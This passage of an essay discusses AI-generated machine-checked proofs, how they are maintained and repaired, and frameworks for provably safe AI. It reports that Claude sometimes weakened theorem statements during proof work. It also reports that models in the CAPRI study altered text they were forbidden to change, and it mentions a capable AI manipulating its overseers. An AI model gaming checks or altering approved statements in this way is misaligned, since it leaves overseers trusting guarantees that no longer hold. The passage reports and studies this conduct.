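The first volunteers to study Alpöge's code, which had comments in only one file, tried to shorten it. They found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the proof and that the rest builds the tools it needs, including whole theories missing from Lean's library. Deleting everything the main theorems didn't use would have saved only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). A much shorter proof would need different arguments.

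On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof in two editions, one of about 300,000 lines with a reading guide and one of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran the shorter edition through six kernels, and all accepted it as a proof of the same five theorems. Jay estimates that it would fill fewer than 1,300 pages, but this assumes the original would fill 250,000. With the corrected figure, the same calculation gives about 300 pages.

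Others have tried to explain the argument. Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps it in 14 components and sums it up in three steps:

1. Find an upper limit for certain sums over the prime numbers. The limit must grow only slightly faster than √x, and it must hold throughout stretches of the number line from Y to Y<sup>3/2</sup>, for values of Y as large as one likes.
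2. Show that a zero of the zeta function with real part above ½ would break this limit. Each zero adds a wave to the sums, and the larger its real part, the faster the wave grows.
3. Use a known symmetry. The zeros that matter come in pairs, mirrored about the line where the real part is ½, so if there are none to the right of that line, there are none to the left.

Steps 2 and 3 use fairly well-understood mathematics. Nearly all the difficulty is in step 1, which uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. If x is a trillion, each chain has about a million lifts.

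Rubinstein wrote a guide for mathematicians with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. McBurnett also describes a shorter account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, which Claude drafted under his direction.

| Version | Length | What it leaves unproved |
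|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean proof | 17 million lines | Nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms |
| Sernau's readable edition | 300,000 lines | The same |
| Sernau's compact edition | 76,000 lines | The same |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses |
| Adriazola's account | 73 pages | Steps that it lists |

In late November, Buzzard said of the hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". By early December, people had a good map of the argument, but no complete account of its hardest step in ordinary mathematical language. Mathematicians are keen to understand the proof, and on 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to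 take years.

### What computer proofs lacked in 1979

Mathematicians and philosophers debated this question long before AI could prove anything difficult. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against verifying software by proof. They held that a written proof doesn't make a theorem trustworthy by itself. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading the proof, explaining it to colleagues, simplifying it and using the theorem in other work, which tends to expose mistakes. They argued that nobody would do this for a proof about a program, because such proofs are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED", and thought this should give him little confidence.

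De Millo and his co-authors were too pessimistic about correctness. They underestimated how much confidence people could get from a small checker they had examined carefully. Hardly anyone reads the proofs of seL4, yet its developers report no functional defects in the verified code since 2009. The Riemann proof went through a social process too, but people examined the statement and the checkers instead of the argument. The rest of the process De Millo and his co-authors described, in which mathematicians put a result into their own words and connect it with others, has only just begun.

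The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko wrote about a real computer proof in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). The four colour theorem is that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must differ. To prove it in 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that any map needing five colours must contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that none could occur in the smallest such map, so no such map exists. The computer's part was far too long for anyone to check by hand.

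Tymoczko thought a proof should be something a person can survey from beginning to end. He imagined mathematicians who accept theorems because Simon, a brilliant Martian, says they are true. Relying on a computer is similar, except that people have evidence that computers are reliable. He concluded that the four colour theorem rests partly on a kind of experiment. The philosopher Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable isn't part of what makes it a proof.

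In 2005, Georges Gonthier used the proof assistant now called Rocq to check the whole four colour proof. This greatly strengthened the evidence Tymoczko described, but it was still evidence about a machine, as is the evidence for the Riemann proof.

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston argued that the aim of mathematics is human understanding, and that proofs are only one way to get it. He thought the controversy over the four colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand why it was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

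As a young man, Thurston produced results faster than other mathematicians could understand them. He proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but his papers were hard to learn from. Within a few years, others had begun to leave the field because they thought he was finishing it off. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining how he thought, and many people joined him. AI systems now produce theorems much faster than Thurston did, so his experience is a reason to worry about more than the Riemann proof.

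### Is believing Lean an appeal to authority?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. They think proofs are special because they give people reasons to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, since anyone can, in principle, check the argument for themselves. They admit that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and that many people therefore regard a formal proof as the ideal. But they think the flood of AI-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

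The point about testimony counts against Lean less than it seems to. Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory and a fast computer can run con-leche on the exported proof in a few minutes, without taking Alpöge's word for anything. They have to trust the checker and the computer, but someone who reads a long paper has to trust their own attention, and usually many earlier papers as well. De Toffoli and Duede's point about intelligibility is stronger, because running con-leche gives someone excellent evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true without teaching them anything about why.

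Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, had made a related argument about the hundreds of papers that OpenAI published in October, a week before Alpöge's release. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he writes that he believes results that Lean has verified, but that doing so is basically an appeal to authority. He follows Descartes, who wanted to accept nothing until he had tried to doubt it. One of his examples is that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. If you try hard to picture a line that meets it in three, you convince yourself that there isn't one and see why. Friedman doesn't think a person knows a theorem in this sense until they have studied it and convinced themselves.

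By this standard, most mathematicians don't know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, since few have studied the proof. They rely on specialists who have. The Riemann proof was new in that it had no such specialists when it came out. David Holmes, one of the people behind a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta Magazine that authorship used to combine the roles of having the idea, taking responsibility for it, and being able to answer further questions. Lean can fill part of the second role by finding mistakes in the proof, but it doesn't help with answering questions. Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, asks contributors to state how much of a paper they understand as well as how much of it an AI wrote.

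Software that works but that nobody can follow has been around for longer than such proofs. Nesterov (2026) points out in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that people happily use chess programs even though nobody can find the chess insights in their millions of numbers. A chess program does its job if it wins, and for some theorems it is similarly enough to be true.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at least partly useful to people who can't follow it. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", as Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, and the new proof confirms them all. Some results needed the generalised version. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a quick way to check whether a number n is prime by running a simple test with a series of small numbers. If the generalised hypothesis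 is true, a bound that Eric Bach published in 1990 means it's enough to try the numbers up to 2(ln n)<sup>2</sup>, which is fewer than a million tests for a 300-digit number. There are other ways to test for primes, but this one is now guaranteed to work, and a programmer can rely on it without understanding the proof.

Someone who builds on a theorem in this way needs only its statement, just as someone who calls a verified sorting program needs only its specification. The company Axiom went further and built on the method. Within ten days of Alpöge's release, it had extended the result to families of other number systems, though its version still assumes three published theorems that it hasn't proved in Lean.

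Explanation can also come later. The mathematician Terence Tao calls this later work "digestion", and thinks its most valuable part comes when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". But it may take a long time. In 1997, two decades after Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem, a team found a simpler one, with 633 arrangements instead of well over a thousand, but it still needed a computer.

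AI should speed this up, since it drafted most of the guides to the Riemann proof. But Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because it tends to explain trivial points at length and hurry over the interesting ones. Lean also didn't check the guides, so readers have to judge for themselves whether an explanation matches the code.

### A machine-checked proof that people understand

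In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. Lean has certified the proof, and human experts have also gone through and understood it, as Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026).

The conjecture is about the limits of quantum computers. Suppose a computer has to answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits, and we count only how many bits it reads. For some structured inputs, a quantum computer can read exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary one. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis suspected that such a large advantage is impossible for most random inputs.

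They had worked out years earlier how an ordinary computer could keep up with a quantum one. The chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, and if the computer makes few readings, the polynomial has a low degree. The ordinary computer reads the bit that most influences the polynomial's value, then the next most influential, and so on until the remaining bits hardly matter. This works only if some bit always has a reasonably large influence, unless the value is already nearly settled. The conjecture was that this condition always holds, but nobody could prove it.

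A certificate would have been enough to establish the theorem here too, because people already knew what followed from it. But experts have also followed the proof, so they can teach it, identify which steps are new, and judge whether the same idea might solve a neighbouring problem. An AI can therefore produce a difficult proof that people can understand. The Riemann proof is hard to follow because it is long and unfamiliar, and shorter versions already exist.

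### What a correct theorem means for encrypted messages

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point nearest a given position, seem to be hard even for quantum computers. New encryption standards rely on that difficulty. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a quantum attack. Lean has checked the proofs, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

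The main theorem is that a quantum computer can solve certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. The US standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, also use structured lattices, so anyone responsible for encrypted data would want to know whether the attack breaks these standards.

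Checking the theorem in Lean can't settle that. Someone has to compare the problems the algorithm solves with the ones the standards rely on for security, and work out how many steps the attack would take at realistic sizes. A typical quasi-polynomial formula is n raised to the power log<sub>2</sub> n. If n is 1,024, this gives 2<sup>100</sup> steps, which is vastly less than 2<sup>1,024</sup> but still far too many to carry out. The actual number of steps depends on details that a theorem about growth rates leaves out.

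A panel of cryptographers did this work in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026). They concluded the attack doesn't break either standard, and advised organisations to keep moving to encryption that should resist quantum computers. On 3 December, the US standards agency NIST said it still had confidence in its standards.

The panel also expects the attack to improve, though no theorem in the four papers proves that it will. To make such a forecast, people have to know why the attack works, which of its limits are fundamental, and which a cleverer argument might remove.

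### When an overseer needs to know why

The first of the five oversight goals is that an artifact meets its specification, and nobody needs to understand the proof to achieve it. The Riemann hypothesis has been a fair test of this, since the checkers settled it while the argument still baffled almost everyone.

The second goal, that the specification matches the intent, requires people to understand the statement and its definitions, which is a much smaller job. They could vet Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis years before anyone has a proof. For the lattice results, people also had to work out how a correct statement applied to the systems they cared about.

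The third goal is to avoid unwanted side effects. In software, a proof can guarantee that a program keeps its secrets even if nobody follows the proof, as long as the theorem covers the ways those secrets could leak. Identifying those ways requires understanding the program and the hardware.

The fourth goal is understanding itself, which a certificate can't provide. How much understanding matters depends on what the artifact is for. Mathematicians want it for its own sake, while a programmer who only needs to test for primes can do without it. Most practical cases are somewhere in between. The lattice attack suggests that people need to know why something works when they have to predict what will happen outside the conditions of the theorem. They often need to know this for the fifth goal, changing the artifact, too, although Axiom's extension of the Riemann proof suggests that AI may do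 some of that work before people understand the artifact.

Not everyone who relies on a result needs this knowledge. The manager of a clinic that protects its patients' records with ML-KEM never has to read a lattice proof. But she depends on cryptographers who understand the attack well enough to warn her before an improved version makes the records readable.

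## Can code and proofs that nobody understands be extended and repaired?

Sooner or later the clinic will want to change its waiting-list program, and a person or an AI will have to work out how. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the knowledge needed for this exists only in the minds of the people who built the program. He called it their "theory" of the program. Programmers who have the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the real world, justify why it is written as it is, and see how best to fit in a new requirement. Naur thought documents could never contain all of this, because fitting in a new requirement depends on seeing that it resembles something the program already does. He compared seeing that resemblance to recognising a face, which nobody can reduce to rules.

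One of his two examples was a compiler. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language and had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and advice from the original authors. In several major cases they proposed patches that would have ruined the design. The original authors saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over without that advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

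Naur wrote that a program dies when the team that has its "theory", his term for the programmers' understanding of it, breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He thought a new team could not recover the theory from the documents alone, and advised them to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh. By his definition, a program that an AI wrote and nobody has read is dead from the start, unless the AI counts as a programmer.

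A formal specification and proof supply some of the missing knowledge. Suppose a programmer wonders why `place`, the function that inserts a patient into the list, uses `≤` and not `<`. If the program comes with a proof of `StableSort`, which requires ties to stay in order of arrival, she can change `≤` to `<` and see where the proof fails. If it comes only with a proof of `CorrectSort`, which allows ties in any order, the changed program can also be proved correct, so she doesn't learn the reason for `≤`. A proof can therefore explain a design choice only if the specification includes the requirement behind it. Neither definition would help her decide whether "children first" should be a new urgency grade or a rule for ties.

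### What happens to a proof when something changes

Suppose the clinic began with `CorrectSort`, and the manager now decides that ties must stay in order of arrival. The program, `sortByKey`, happens to do this already. The old theorem is still true and Lean still accepts it, but it no longer guarantees everything the clinic needs. If an AI later writes a faster sort and proves that it satisfies `CorrectSort`, Chloe could end up ahead of Ana without any error message. Somebody has to notice that the requirement has changed and replace `CorrectSort` with `StableSort`.

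The part of the old proof about ascending order carries over. The main new step is to prove this:

```lean
theorem filter_place (r : Record) (xs : List Record) (k : Nat) :
    (place r xs).filter (fun s => s.key == k) =
      (r :: xs).filter (fun s => s.key == k)
```

If we look only at the patients with one particular grade, placing a new record in the list has the same effect as putting it at the front, because `place` moves a record only past patients with a strictly lower grade number. Induction then extends the result to the whole sort.

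If the clinic later decides that children go first within each grade, an AI can add an age to each record and change the comparison in `place`. `StableSort` is then false, because a child can overtake an adult with the same grade who arrived earlier. Nobody can repair its proof, and the failure is useful because it shows that the new rule contradicts the old one. `CorrectSort` is still true, but its proof will probably break because it follows the structure of the old code.

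Proofs can also break when nobody has changed the program or its requirements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a recheck of 26 small Lean files in November 2026. Two no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Eight theorems in other files now also depended on the axiom of choice, because Lean had dropped one proof of a basic fact and its automatic search found another that used that axiom. The site fixed both problems without changing any theorem. Only one of its 25 sets of instructions for rechecking the files had specified a version of Lean, so readers who followed the others got different results depending on when they tried.

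### The cost of keeping proofs up to date

The team behind seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, had to update its proofs many times. Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that small optimisations took little work to reverify. A new operation that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week's work to prove. But one change to how programs reply to messages affected less than 5% of the code and took about a person-year to reverify, because facts used throughout the proof depended on it. The number of lines changed is therefore a poor guide to how much work reverification takes. However, the team no longer had to fix bugs in the verified code, which is a common type of maintenance.

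Researchers have tried to automate this work, which they call proof repair. Talia Ringer and colleagues developed a method for changes to data types, and *Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences* (2026) works out the mathematics behind it. The method takes the old and new versions of a type, along with a way to translate between them, and rewrites the programs and proofs to use the new version. For example, if the clinic stored each record as a pair of name and grade, every step of the old proof would have a counterpart in the new one. Adding an age is harder, because no translation can supply the ages missing from the old records.

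Many broken proofs need only a small repair. A programmer might tidy up `place` by moving its comparison into a separate helper function. A proof that has Lean expand the definition of `place` may then get stuck at the helper's name. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested a fix that adds one name to the proof, which repaired 109 of the 139 broken proofs it could be applied to. The fix worked for 51 of 54 reference proofs but only 58 of 85 proofs by three specialised AI models from 2025. The models' proofs may have depended on the exact form of the code in more ways than the reference proofs did.

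### An AI repairs the proof of a garbage collector

Other changes make the central idea of a proof false. Shengyi Wang's *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes one such case, in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex helped. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory another program no longer needs. Most data becomes useless soon after a program creates it, so the collector usually looks for garbage only among the newest objects. It follows pointers from the running program to find the new objects still in use, and copies them to an area of memory for older objects.

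The original proof relied on older objects never pointing to newer ones. This was true as long as programs couldn't alter an object after creating it, because a new object could point only to things that already existed. The developers then wanted to let programs alter objects, which meant an old object could point to a new one. If nothing else pointed to the new object, the collector would discard it while the program still needed it. The new version of the collector records every pointer from an old object to a new one in a "remembered set" and follows those pointers too.

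The old proof could not be patched because it relied on a fact that was now false. Codex proposed replacing that fact with the condition that every pointer from an older object to a newer one is in the remembered set. Wang judged this to be the right condition, and Codex then worked out its consequences through the rest of the proof. The work took 12 days in spring 2026. Codex was active for about 59 hours, and Wang gave it 415 prompts. Codex could add intermediate results on its own, but it had to discuss any change to a definition with Wang.

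Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April. Two days later, an audit found that the specification of the C program still assumed there were no pointers from older objects to newer ones. The guarantee therefore excluded the programs that the new version was meant to support, even though Rocq had accepted every proof. People had written that assumption years earlier, when it was correct, and nobody had removed it.

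This case gives Naur some support, because only someone who knew what the collector was for could see that the specification was out of date. But Codex found the crucial new condition by working with the existing code and proofs, and Naur thought only a program's makers could have that sort of insight. Codex had a capable supervisor and a project that people had spent years preparing, so this one success doesn't show how an AI would do alone.

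An AI's tools also affect how well it repairs proofs. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Claude could only edit files and recompile them, and its repairs often fell into cycles in which one fix caused the next error. Codex could use Rocq to see what remained to be proved at any point in a proof, which Wang says shortened many of these cycles.

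### Repairs that change the theorem

In the same project, as with the Axon compiler, Claude sometimes weakened a statement to make it easier to prove. This risk is greater during maintenance, because people have already approved the theorem and may not read it again.

Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *CAPRI*, measured how often an AI changes something it shouldn't while repairing a proof. They tested five ways of getting a language model to fix 12 broken Isabelle proofs, three times each. Of the 180 attempts, 138 produced a valid repair. Isabelle accepted another six in which the model had altered text it wasn't allowed to change. All six came from setups in which the model could edit the whole file and try repeatedly. When it could edit only the proof, it never made a forbidden change and succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts, compared with 31 of 36 in the corresponding setup with full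 access. Restricting an AI to the proof therefore seems well worth the slightly lower repair rate.

Small changes can also add up over a long project. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) calls this "theory drift". The researchers used ChatGPT to explore proofs about a system with two tanks. When they later compared the result with their original outline, they found changes to definitions and assumptions, and even to the project's public claims about what was proved.

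One remedy is to record exactly what a person has approved. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that stores each reviewer's decision with a fingerprint of the Lean statement and of every definition it depends on. An approval stands if only the formatting changes, but if a definition changes, every approved theorem that uses it goes back to a reviewer. In a simulation on 229 pairs of consecutive versions of Mathlib, only 118 of 12,898 approvals needed a second look. At that rate, people could keep reviewing statements even if they no longer read the proofs.

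At the clinic, the tool would alert the manager if an AI edited `CorrectSort`, but not if she changed her mind about ties, because that wouldn't change the Lean files.

### Maintaining millions of lines

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme test of whether people can reuse AI-written work. Sebastian Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's developers, counts 60,475 files in it, compared with 8,312 in Mathlib. The median file is 63 lines long, compared with 186 in Mathlib, probably because the platform the agents used gives each main theorem its own file and keeps statements separate from proofs.

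The agents needed that platform because they had a version of Naur's problem. Anthropic reports that in their first attempts the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, which keeps a map of how the theorems depend on each other and a plain-language description of each one. These records, a kind of documentation Naur considered secondary, seem to have given the agents enough shared knowledge to finish.

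It is less clear whether anyone will build on the result. Kevin Buzzard told Anthropic that such AI-written proofs are now robust enough to build on. But six weeks after the announcement, he and six other Lean experts wrote that this one "probably has little ongoing value". *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) also describes an AI-written proof about packing spheres in higher dimensions. The team already working on the eight-dimensional case tried to clean up the AI's code but found it easier to start again, still with a lot of help from AI.

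The two judgments are compatible because Claude built one layer of its proof on another, but built them for a single purpose. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude proved several deep theorems only in the special cases it needed. For *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare the code with the original papers and found that some intermediate results apply only to Frey curves, which the proof constructs from a supposed counterexample to Fermat's theorem. These results are correct, but mathematicians working on other curves can't use them as they stand.

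The size of the code is another obstacle. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard reports that the code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. He is continuing his own project, partly because he promised his funders a document that lets people explore the modern proof. Mathlib has little capacity to take on such code. It doesn't accept AI reviews, and The Next Web reports that about 3,000 proposed changes are already open.

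If people want only the final theorem, nobody has to maintain the code. They can keep a copy with the matching versions of Lean and Mathlib and recheck it whenever they like. But if others build on a library, someone has to update it as Lean and Mathlib change.

Tau Ceti, a public library of mathematics in Lean, is an experiment in leaving that work to AI. People decide what the library should contain and write the rules for reviewing it, and AI systems write, review and repair the code. Every hour, a program looks for a recent working version of Mathlib. When it starts an update, AI workers repair whatever the new version has broken, and the result must pass a full build, a check of its axioms and a review before it is added to the library. The AI reviewers are told to look for mistranslated definitions and statements that are only vacuously true. The project acknowledges that its AI-written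 definitions aren't trustworthy at first, and hopes to establish trust by proving further theorems with them. It is too new to show whether AI can maintain a library for decades, which is how long Mathlib's maintainers need theirs to last.

*The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, from the company Axiom, describes a library of some 16 million lines that translates a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Every definition and theorem has a link to the matching passage in the book, which makes the library easier to navigate and gives mathematicians who know the book a good idea of what the code is for. AI can also help restructure a finished proof, as it did with the shorter versions of the Riemann proof.

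### How well people know code that AI wrote for them

Most experiments on what people understand about AI-written code use ordinary programs without proofs. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior programmers completed short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The assistant saved about two minutes, which could have been chance. People who had asked the AI to explain things scored much higher than those who had let it do the work, but participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with.

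*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for other people to change. Its 151 participants were nearly all professional developers. The first group added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. New participants, who didn't know the original developers, then developed the resulting code further without AI. They worked about as fast on the AI-assisted code as on the rest. AI had also made the first group faster, by a median of about 31%.

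The experiments suggest that AI-written code isn't necessarily harder to understand, but that people who delegate the writing learn less about it. Naur would have expected the second result. In both studies the programs were small and a person had supervised the AI, so the results don't show how a team would cope with 100,000 lines that nobody had read. AI-written proofs might be even harder to cope with, as the sphere-packing team found.

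### Could the clinic throw the program away?

Naur's advice to discard a dead program was hard to follow in 1985, but AI has made it easy for small programs. Programmers already treat machine code this way. They change the source code and compile it again instead of patching the machine code by hand. If the specification can take the place of the source code, as Martin Kleppmann's comparison suggests, the clinic never has to repair `sortByKey`, because it can change the specification and ask an AI for a new program and proof. Patches then can't pile up over the years as they did in Naur's compiler. The clinic could also use a different AI each time.

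This works only if the specification includes everything people rely on. If the clinic's specification is still `CorrectSort`, the new program might reverse the order of ties, which the old one happened to get right. The main theorem about the compression library lean-zip has a similar gap. An AI could write a new compressor and decompressor that together satisfy the theorem but can't open any of the files people compressed with the old version. To rule this out, the specification would also have to define the file format.

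Replacing a large program or proof is still expensive. The Next Web estimates that Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem would have cost about $300,000 at Anthropic's public prices. But a program made of separately specified parts can be replaced one part at a time.

The more serious objection is that people who can't repair a program themselves depend on an AI to do it. Suppose the waiting-list screen freezes while the AI service is down. If the sorting program has a correctness proof, the fault is more likely to be in the code around it, so somebody at the clinic or its supplier should understand that code, which may be quite short. The clinic should also keep the last working version and be able to run the list on paper for a day. These ordinary precautions don't require anyone to have read the sorting program.

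In a dispute, people need to understand the specification. If a parent complains that a sick child waited behind an adult, the manager can use `StableSort` to show that the two had the same grade and the adult arrived first. The clinic must decide whether that rule was right, and the staff may disagree. Somebody has to remember why they chose it and what else would change if they dropped it. This knowledge is a theory in Naur's sense, but it covers only four or five lines and the clinic's own work, so it is much easier to maintain than a theory of the whole program.

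If the clinic learns that the AI it used was unreliable or even hostile, the theorem about the old program still guarantees whatever it covers. For everything else, and for all future changes, the clinic would need another AI or a programmer. Either could start from the specification, which is much better than having only unread code.

The clinic can find out in advance whether that would work. It can give the specification to a second AI from another company, ask for a new program with a proof, and run both programs on a few months of real waiting lists. If their outputs differ, the specification leaves something open, and the manager can decide whether it matters while the first AI is still available to help.

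## Can proofs guarantee the safety of AI systems that act in the world?

A sorting program takes in a list and returns a list, so a specification can describe everything a clinic wants from it. Suppose the clinic also wants an AI to control its patients' insulin pumps. Whether a dose is safe depends on what the patient has eaten and how their body responds, and these facts aren't in the program. Somebody has to describe patients mathematically before anyone can prove that the AI won't hurt them.

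Some researchers want safety proofs for AI systems far more capable than any person. Critics doubt that anyone can describe the world well enough for such proofs to guarantee safety.

### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the boldest case for relying on proofs. They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as people can, and about the more capable AI that may follow. Such an AI might manipulate its overseers and find security holes they missed. But it couldn't prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible, so Tegmark and Omohundro want everything dangerous to depend on proofs.

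Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. Tegmark and Omohundro think these networks are too messy to verify. They would use neural networks to discover useful methods, then have AI rewrite those methods as ordinary code with a proof that the code meets its specification. Powerful hardware would check the proof and would not run any program without one. AI could write the code and the proof, but not the software that checks the proof.

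The hardware matters because anyone can download some AI models and retrain them to do harm. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, get a lab to make its DNA, and spread it with drones. Under their proposal, the design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage.

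They call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic, a standard formal language. By this theorem, any statement true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and that a powerful AI may find it.

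The argument works in principle for a computer that the axioms describe completely. The computer has finitely many states, so either some input leads to a bad state or one could list every reachable state and confirm that none is bad. But one gigabyte of memory has about 2<sup>8,000,000,000</sup> possible states, so a safe system may have no proof that anyone could find or store. Outside the computer, a proof may be missing because the axioms leave something out. If they don't include the fact that insulin wears off, nobody can prove that last week's dose is harmless today, but that doesn't give an AI a way to make it harmful. The argument therefore shows that people can't be certain a system is safe without a proof, but it doesn't show that every unproved system is unsafe.

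Tegmark and Omohundro admit that parts of their plan don't exist yet. Nobody has hardware that provably detects every physical attempt to tamper with it. They also worry that only an AGI could turn all of a neural network's knowledge into code, and that by then it might be too late. Fully automatic proof was also missing in 2023, but AI has since become very good at it.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

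Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, developed these ideas into a general framework. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A "guaranteed safe" system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- **A world model** takes the state of the world and an action, and gives the probabilities of what could happen next. For the pump, it describes how a patient's blood sugar responds to food and insulin.
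- **A safety specification** assigns a number from 0 to 1 to the AI's way of choosing actions, based on the world model. The number could be the probability that a patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low within a day.
- **A verifier** calculates that number or proves a limit on it. The clinic can use the AI if the number is low enough.

The framework is less strict than the 2023 plan. It allows neural networks and doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI chooses its actions. It also accepts a limit on the probability of harm when nobody can prove that harm is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no numerical guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where people know how much of the system they haven't yet covered.

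They have a similar scale for world models. At the top, the system needs no world model because its specification holds in every possible world. `CorrectSort` is such a specification because it depends only on the lists. A specification for the pump can't hold in every possible world, because in some imaginable worlds even a tiny dose of insulin is fatal.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't provide the same assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also point out that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

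### How much is a one-in-a-million guarantee worth?

Suppose the verifier has proved that, in the world model, the probability of harm to a patient on any day is at most ε. Real patients won't match the model exactly. Let δ be the largest difference between the probability that the model gives to any event and the event's real probability. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. Harm is one such event, so:

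> real probability of harm ≤ probability of harm in the model + δ ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the real probability could be as high as 1.0001%. With a thousand patients a day, the clinic could expect up to ten cases daily, while the model predicts at most one every thousand days. Even a proof that harm never happens in the model would lower the limit only to 1%, though the true risk may be far smaller.

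The chance of an error also grows over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example in which the model has a probability of at most e of being wrong at each step. A guarantee over n steps then holds in reality with probability at least (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. If the pump adjusts its dose every five minutes and e is one in 10,000, this lower bound is 97% after a day but only 42% after 30 days. Partly for this reason, they suggest approving an AI for limited periods, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and having a reliable backup. The backup can't just switch the pump off, since going without insulin is dangerous too.

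If three million patient-days of testing passed without harm, the clinic could be 95% confident that the daily risk was below one in a million, provided the days were independent and similar. It wouldn't need a proof to reach that conclusion. A proof adds more when people can test the parts of the model separately, such as how quickly insulin acts and how often sensors fail. They can then use the same model to verify each new version of the AI without repeating the trial.

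The framework can also avoid relying on exact probabilities. A world model can give a set of possibilities, and the verifier must prove that the AI is safe under all of them. The pump's model might cover everything from a patient eating nothing to eating a huge meal. If the truth is in the set, the limit ε holds in reality and there is no δ to add. But the set has to be wide enough to include the truth and narrow enough that some useful dose is provably safe.

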